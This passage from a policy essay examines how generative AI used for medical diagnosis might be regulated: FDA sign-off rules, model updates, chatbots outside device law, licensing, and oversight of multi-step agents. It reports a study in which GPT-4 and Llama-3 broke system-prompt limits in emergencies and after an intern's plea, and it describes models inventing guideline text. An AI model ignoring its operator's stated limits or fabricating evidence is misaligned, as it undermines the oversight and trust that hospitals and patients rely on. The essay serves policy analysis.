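The EU's AI Act puts some of these duties on the supplier. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build AI systems on those models. The documentation must help those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations. This duty took effect in August 2025 for new models, although suppliers of many open-source models are exempt. Article 25, one of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, will also require a written agreement on the information and technical access that a supplier gives the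 maker of a high-risk system.

Neither article requires a supplier to keep an old version available for as long as hospitals use it. The device maker must still show that its own product complies. An unforeseen model change could count as a substantial modification and lead to a new assessment.

### Who should be responsible when the model changes?

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) that the commenters included patients, health care providers and device companies.

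Provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them, Vaidya reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). This argument is particularly strong when a model supplier makes the change, but it leaves open how to divide responsibility between the supplier and the device maker. A device maker that bears all of it has good reason to negotiate for pinned model versions and advance notice of changes, but a small company may lack the bargaining power to get them.

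The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. Its general position is that physicians should direct health AI, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The AMA's separate liability framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (2026). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts, which can settle in advance who pays for a claim.

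Sharing responsibility makes sense because each party can detect different failures. A maker can compare versions on thousands of cases, a hospital can check whether the new version suits its patients, and a doctor can notice that an answer doesn't fit the patient being examined.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing products on them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, also asks FDA not to let a product's position automatically determine how FDA reviews it. The Chamber argues that if a small difference in wording led to much heavier regulation, makers would design products around the boundary instead of the risk.

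The Chamber also wants FDA to consider whether a person reviews the output before it affects the patient, how qualified that reviewer is, and how urgent the decision is. These factors are relevant, but a maker that wants FDA to count human review in its favor should have to show how well the review works.

The Chamber prefers to test specific tasks and to avoid the word "competency", which could suggest that software has general, human-like ability. It asks makers to list where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't. Such a list would help clinicians more than a high overall score, particularly if the maker updated it with each version.

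Device companies have disagreed about how much new regulation they need. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised FDA's paper and warned that, without federal leadership, companies could face a patchwork of rules. In an earlier debate, the device makers' association AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology said that FDA needed to update its review pathways (Al-Faruque, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, 2025).

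Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed FDA's focus on monitoring. She told MedTech Dive that suppliers of AI tools should make sure their products keep working well, but don't always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. FDA's paper covers only products that legally count as medical devices, so its proposals wouldn't apply to a general chatbot outside that definition, even if a doctor uses it to help make a diagnosis.

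## Can sign-off rules govern a general-purpose chatbot used for diagnosis?

Sign-off rules can govern a clinician who asks a chatbot a short question and can check the answer. They don't cover a patient who asks the same question at home, and they work poorly for software that carries out many steps before anyone reviews its work. The FDA has not cleared general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for diagnosis, so their makers can replace the underlying model without the tests a device maker would have to pass.

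### How a chatbot stays outside device law

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A company can therefore avoid device law by describing another purpose for its chatbot, even if the chatbot can suggest diagnoses. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which uses people's uploaded health records to help them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI stated in its announcement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026).

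Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in that article that the disclaimer shouldn't settle whether the product is intended for diagnosis. FDA can infer a maker's intent from any relevant source, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. Martin and Peile conclude that releasing a health product without guardrails against diagnostic use is itself evidence of intent.

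A lack of guardrails is limited evidence that a chatbot is a medical device, because a search engine also answers questions about symptoms without becoming one. The argument is stronger for a product with "Health" in its name that reads the user's own records. If FDA accepted it, the exemption for decision support software wouldn't help OpenAI, because Criterion 3 covers only advice to health professionals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the revised guidance doesn't specifically address patient-facing tools or AI.

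MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are outside FDA oversight for now. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the publication that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

Some companies set a sign-off rule themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, classes medical diagnosis as a high-risk use. Its policy requires a suitably qualified person to check the AI's contribution, according to a spokesperson quoted in The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*. This is a condition of using the product, so the duty falls on the customer. Someone asking about their own rash at home usually has no professional to review the answer. Warnings in the conversation could at least remind such users of the risk, but *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found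 that models had become less likely to include them.

### How many people use chatbots this way?

The best figures on clinicians' use of AI concern OpenEvidence, an AI platform for medical questions. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The study covered US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who submitted 270 million queries over that period. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries, or roughly 37 million if that share holds for all of them. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are less able to recognise a wrong answer.

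Surveys suggest diagnosis is still a minority use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% covers physicians who use AI or are aware of it in their practice. It includes the 72% who reported at least one use and another 9% who weren't sure which uses their practice offered. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care. That can influence a diagnosis too, such as when a doctor asks which conditions to rule out under a guideline. The survey covered tasks rather than products, so it doesn't show how many physicians used a general chatbot and how many used a medical product.

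A later survey by Doximity, which sells software to physicians, found that more than half of respondents used AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some Americans also use chatbots to help make their own diagnoses, and that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Finding an answer helpful doesn't show that it was right, particularly if the person never sees a doctor about it.

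### Can instructions keep a chatbot within the exemption?

A hospital might try to keep a general-purpose model within the exemption by instructing it to offer only information and options. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether such instructions work. They told 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as decision support in a doctor's office. They also told the models that the software had no FDA authorisation and must not give a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive, especially in an emergency.

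The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they asked for advice on preventive care and then described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. Finally, they added a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do, to see whether it would persuade the model to break its instructions. They ran every scenario five times because the answers varied, which gave 25 answers per model for each request. They then repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

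The table converts their percentages into the number of answers, out of 25, that contained device-like advice.

| Request | GPT-4, instructions only | GPT-4, with examples | Llama-3, instructions only | Llama-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency | 25 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| Emergency, with the intern's plea | 20 | 17 | 9 | 19 |

Adding examples did not change the total number of violations in the plain emergency requests. When the requests included the intern's plea, adding examples slightly reduced GPT-4's violations and more than doubled Llama-3's. The zero counts for preventive care omit four cases in which Llama-3 began to display device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal, so a fast reader could have seen the advice.

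Advice that breaks a chatbot's instructions can still be good. A patient might die if a chatbot followed its instructions and didn't mention naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, although their own table lists aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose, for which it isn't a standard treatment. Device-like output also doesn't automatically make a chatbot a device, because its legal status depends on what the maker intends. The experiment shows that a written instruction doesn't reliably keep a model's answers within the purpose its maker or a hospital has stated.

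It also shows that the same instructions produced violations in every plain emergency answer from GPT-4 and in about half of those from Llama-3. An update that switched models could therefore make a hospital's tool give orders more often, even if the hospital kept its instructions and sign-off rule the same.

Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. Better models may follow such instructions more closely, but they may also be more likely to give specific advice in an emergency. The FDA has revised its guidance since the study, but software for urgent decisions still falls outside the exemption.

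### Does a written reason show the basis for the advice?

At the March 2026 town hall, a participant asked how Criterion 4 applies to large language models. FDA answered that such software may meet the criterion if it can "sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. Officials offered no separate test for language models and pointed to the guidance's general advice on software and labelling. In an interview in Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, Weissman says that nobody has clearly defined what it means to understand the basis for a recommendation.

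"Basis" could mean what caused the software to give its answer, or the evidence that supports it. Suppose a chatbot suggests a blood clot in the lung and cites the patient's recent long flight, fast pulse and swollen leg. A doctor can confirm all three findings and knows that they make a clot more likely. The doctor has then reviewed the evidence for the answer, but can't tell whether it led the model to that answer. The doctor may have typed "I'm worried about a clot", and the model may have been influenced more by that remark than by the swollen leg.

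Researchers can test for such an influence by running the case several times with the remark and several times without it, since the answers vary. If removing the remark changes the diagnosis but the written reasons never mention it, those reasons omitted something that affected the result. A doctor in clinic has no time to run this test. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article by the medical researcher Shiyi Xu, takes the demanding view that the true basis of a chatbot's diagnosis is a long series of probabilities for pieces of text, which no clinician can usefully inspect. On that view, no generated explanation could satisfy Criterion 4.

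Xu describes the model correctly but draws too strict a legal conclusion. Doctors can't fully report what caused their own judgements either, and colleagues still review those judgements by checking the evidence. The statute doesn't say whether the "basis" for a recommendation means its causes or the evidence for it, and reviewing the evidence fits the statute's purpose of keeping the professional from relying primarily on the software.

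Even under this reading, a plausible paragraph isn't enough, because clinicians also need the account FDA recommends of how the software was developed and validated. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model may be unable to provide this, because suppliers often don't disclose what was in their training data. A maker that says its chatbot isn't for diagnosis also has no reason to publish a validation study for that use.

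A source the chatbot cites may not exist, may not support the claim, or may support it only for patients unlike the one in the clinic. Xu considers a real source that doesn't support the claim more insidious than an invented one, because a clinician can detect the problem only by reading the source. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests that sources can mislead physicians when they appear to support a claim.

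Xu gives a hypothetical example involving apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. An 82-year-old patient weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.7 mg/dL. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but the drug's prescribing information halves it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model reads the record correctly but recommends the full dose and invents guideline text to support it. A hurried doctor approves the dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

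Xu uses the case to argue that fluent but false evidence can defeat a doctor's review. A doctor could have found the mistake in about a minute by comparing the patient's three numbers with the official label, whereas reading the model's explanation carefully would have made the wrong dose look better supported. Diagnosis often has no equivalent of the label, so checking takes longer.

A written reason helps even less when the right diagnosis is missing. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general-practice trainees in Germany said they used language models to find diagnoses they hadn't thought of. Several formed their own view first. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Forming a view first is sensible, but physicians in the dermatology study sometimes gave up correct answers even after answering first.

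Models have been weak at listing possible diagnoses. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4 on 29 cases from a widely used medical reference, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The lead author, Arya Rao, said the models struggled at the start of a case, when there was little information. Newer models may do better, but checking a model's reasons for the diagnoses it lists won't show a doctor which ones it left out.

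FDA's answer is therefore defensible for advice that a clinician can check against the patient's record and a source the clinician opens independently. It is weak if the only support is the model's own text. FDA doesn't require it, but makers could provide better evidence by planting mistakes in a product's answers, measuring how often clinicians find them with the explanations available, and repeating the test after the model changes.

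### What sign-off takes for granted

A radiologist's signature on a report is a meaningful check because the radiologist knows the task, can judge the image and has time to look at it. Later tests may show whether the report was right, and a regulated maker has to account for changes to the software. The table shows how far these conditions hold for chatbots and agents that FDA has not cleared. Agents are programs that carry out a task in several steps with little human input.

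| What sign-off presupposes | Clinician's chatbot | Patient's chatbot | Agent that takes many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined task | Partly: the clinician sets the question, but the product has no fixed scope | No | Partly: the goal may be clear, but the agent chooses the steps |
| A qualified reviewer | Usually, but less so outside the clinician's specialty | No | Only if a clinician reviews the work |
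| A case small enough to check | Often, for a short answer | Rarely | Not if there are many steps |
| An outcome that later shows who was right | Sometimes, but often late | Sometimes, but rarely compared with the answer | Sometimes for the result, seldom for each step |
| A maker answerable for changes | Not under device law, though a contract may help | No | Not under device law, though a contract may help |

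A chatbot used by a clinician comes closest to fitting ordinary sign-off rules. A hospital can improve the fit by limiting the questions staff may ask, requiring them to check answers against named sources, and buying a version that the supplier agrees not to change without notice. If a doctor uses a personal account, however, the hospital may not know which model gave the answer.

The main problem for patients who use a chatbot on their own is that no clinician reviews its answers, and no sign-off rule can change that. Physicians seem to recognise this. In the American Medical Association survey, many accepted that patients would ask AI general health questions, but nearly half never wanted patients to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. The product itself would have to protect patients, for example through tests of how reliably each new version tells people with dangerous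 symptoms to seek care.

An agent creates a different problem because it can make a mistake at any of many steps. Suppose it takes 40 steps to read a patient's record, select relevant results, compare them with guidelines and draft a diagnosis. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, there is a 33% chance of at least one mistake. A doctor who spent a minute checking each step would need 40 minutes. If the doctor read only the draft, they might not notice that the agent had overlooked an abnormal blood test at the third step, because the draft could still be consistent.

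A workflow can also appear supervised while leaving some decisions to the chatbot alone. Xu imagines a clinic where a chatbot assesses patients' suicide risk and clinicians examine only results above a set threshold. The clinic calls this supervised use, but the chatbot in effect decides alone about everyone it rates as low risk. Xu would assign legal liability according to how independently the software works in practice, whatever its official category. This test is fairer than relying on the category, but applying it would require records of what clinicians actually reviewed.

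### Should clinical AI need a licence?

Some proposals would treat clinical AI more like a clinician. A doctor passes exams, works under supervision, and then practises under a licence that a state board can suspend. The competency assessment in FDA's discussion paper follows part of this system, but FDA would still authorise the AI as a device rather than license it to practise.

Weissman and colleagues suggest a new way to authorise "generalized" decision support without tying a product to particular conditions. They also mention a firm-based approach, in which the regulator would assess the company instead of each product, though they warn that it offers uncertain guarantees of safety. Both ideas are attractive because a model that can discuss any symptom doesn't fit a system that clears one use at a time. But Weissman told Penn LDI that he didn't think anyone yet knew how to ensure safety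 across so broad a scope.

Exam scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform with real users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) notes that language models now score nearly perfectly on medical licensing exams but don't necessarily perform as well in real settings. In the Mass General Brigham results, for example, a test of the final diagnosis alone would have missed the models' main weakness. Supervised practice would be a better test, and Utah's prescribing pilots already resemble it.

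Updates are a deeper problem because a company can replace a model overnight and keep its name. A doctor's knowledge and habits change gradually, so colleagues who know the doctor can usually follow the change. A licence for a model would therefore have to cover a specific version and require at least a partial reassessment when the model changed. Licensing trusted companies instead would let them release new versions freely and leave clinicians to discover the new mistakes themselves.

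A regulator might hesitate to suspend a widely used model because every hospital using it would lose it at once, whereas suspending a doctor affects only that doctor's patients. Yet the same fault could be harming patients in all those hospitals. A doctor also has a career to lose, so a software licence would need to make the company face an equivalent penalty.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question FDA's authority over devices capable of doing a doctor's job and expect confusion between regulators. The concern is reasonable, because FDA regulates products while the states license the people who practise medicine. The American Medical Association objects to blurring the two, and its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool that supports care from the practice of medicine.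 Physicians have a professional interest in that distinction, but it does keep an identifiable person responsible for the patient.

Supervised trials and repeated assessment would be worth adopting even without the licence. They would give regulators evidence about a particular version, and nobody would have to decide whether software can practise medicine before using them.

### Sign-off as a model for other work

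Rules like clinical sign-off already exist outside medicine. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in fields such as recruitment, and Green's survey covered similar policies in government. Anthropic's requirement for professional review is especially relevant because Anthropic makes a general-purpose model and asks its customers to supply the qualified reviewer. These rules share medicine's assumption that a person can judge the output, but medicine's methods may not all suit them.

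Version records work well for general-purpose chatbots too. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that reports on clinical uses of language models state the model's name and version, the dates of use, the prompt, the sources it retrieved and the human oversight. When a supplier doesn't disclose an exact version or promise to keep it stable, the article advises keeping transcripts or representative outputs so that others can interpret the findings after the model is no longer available. A bank or law firm could keep the same records for the same reason.

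Staged release also works outside medicine, provided the stages start again after an important update. A company could let an AI agent draft refunds for staff to approve, then let it issue small ones alone, and return to staff approval when the supplier replaces the model. Audits of random samples work in any field where an expert can determine the right answer afterwards. They may even work better outside medicine, because errors can surface sooner. A programmer can often test new code within minutes, while a radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed cancer.

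A rule that someone able to judge each output must approve it is much harder to transfer. It suits a lawyer who asks for one contract clause, because the lawyer can read the clause and knows the law. A manager who can't program but approves an agent's code is in the same position as a patient using a chatbot, since neither can judge the output. Even a qualified reviewer may have too many outputs to check. If an agent makes 500 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to check, reviewing them all would take nearly 17 hours, compared with 100 minutes for a 10% sample.

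The sample would leave 450 decisions unchecked, so it suits only cases where people can correct mistakes later. For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, a company can limit what the agent can do without permission. A spending cap, for example, still limits the loss when a new version makes a mistake that no reviewer recognises.
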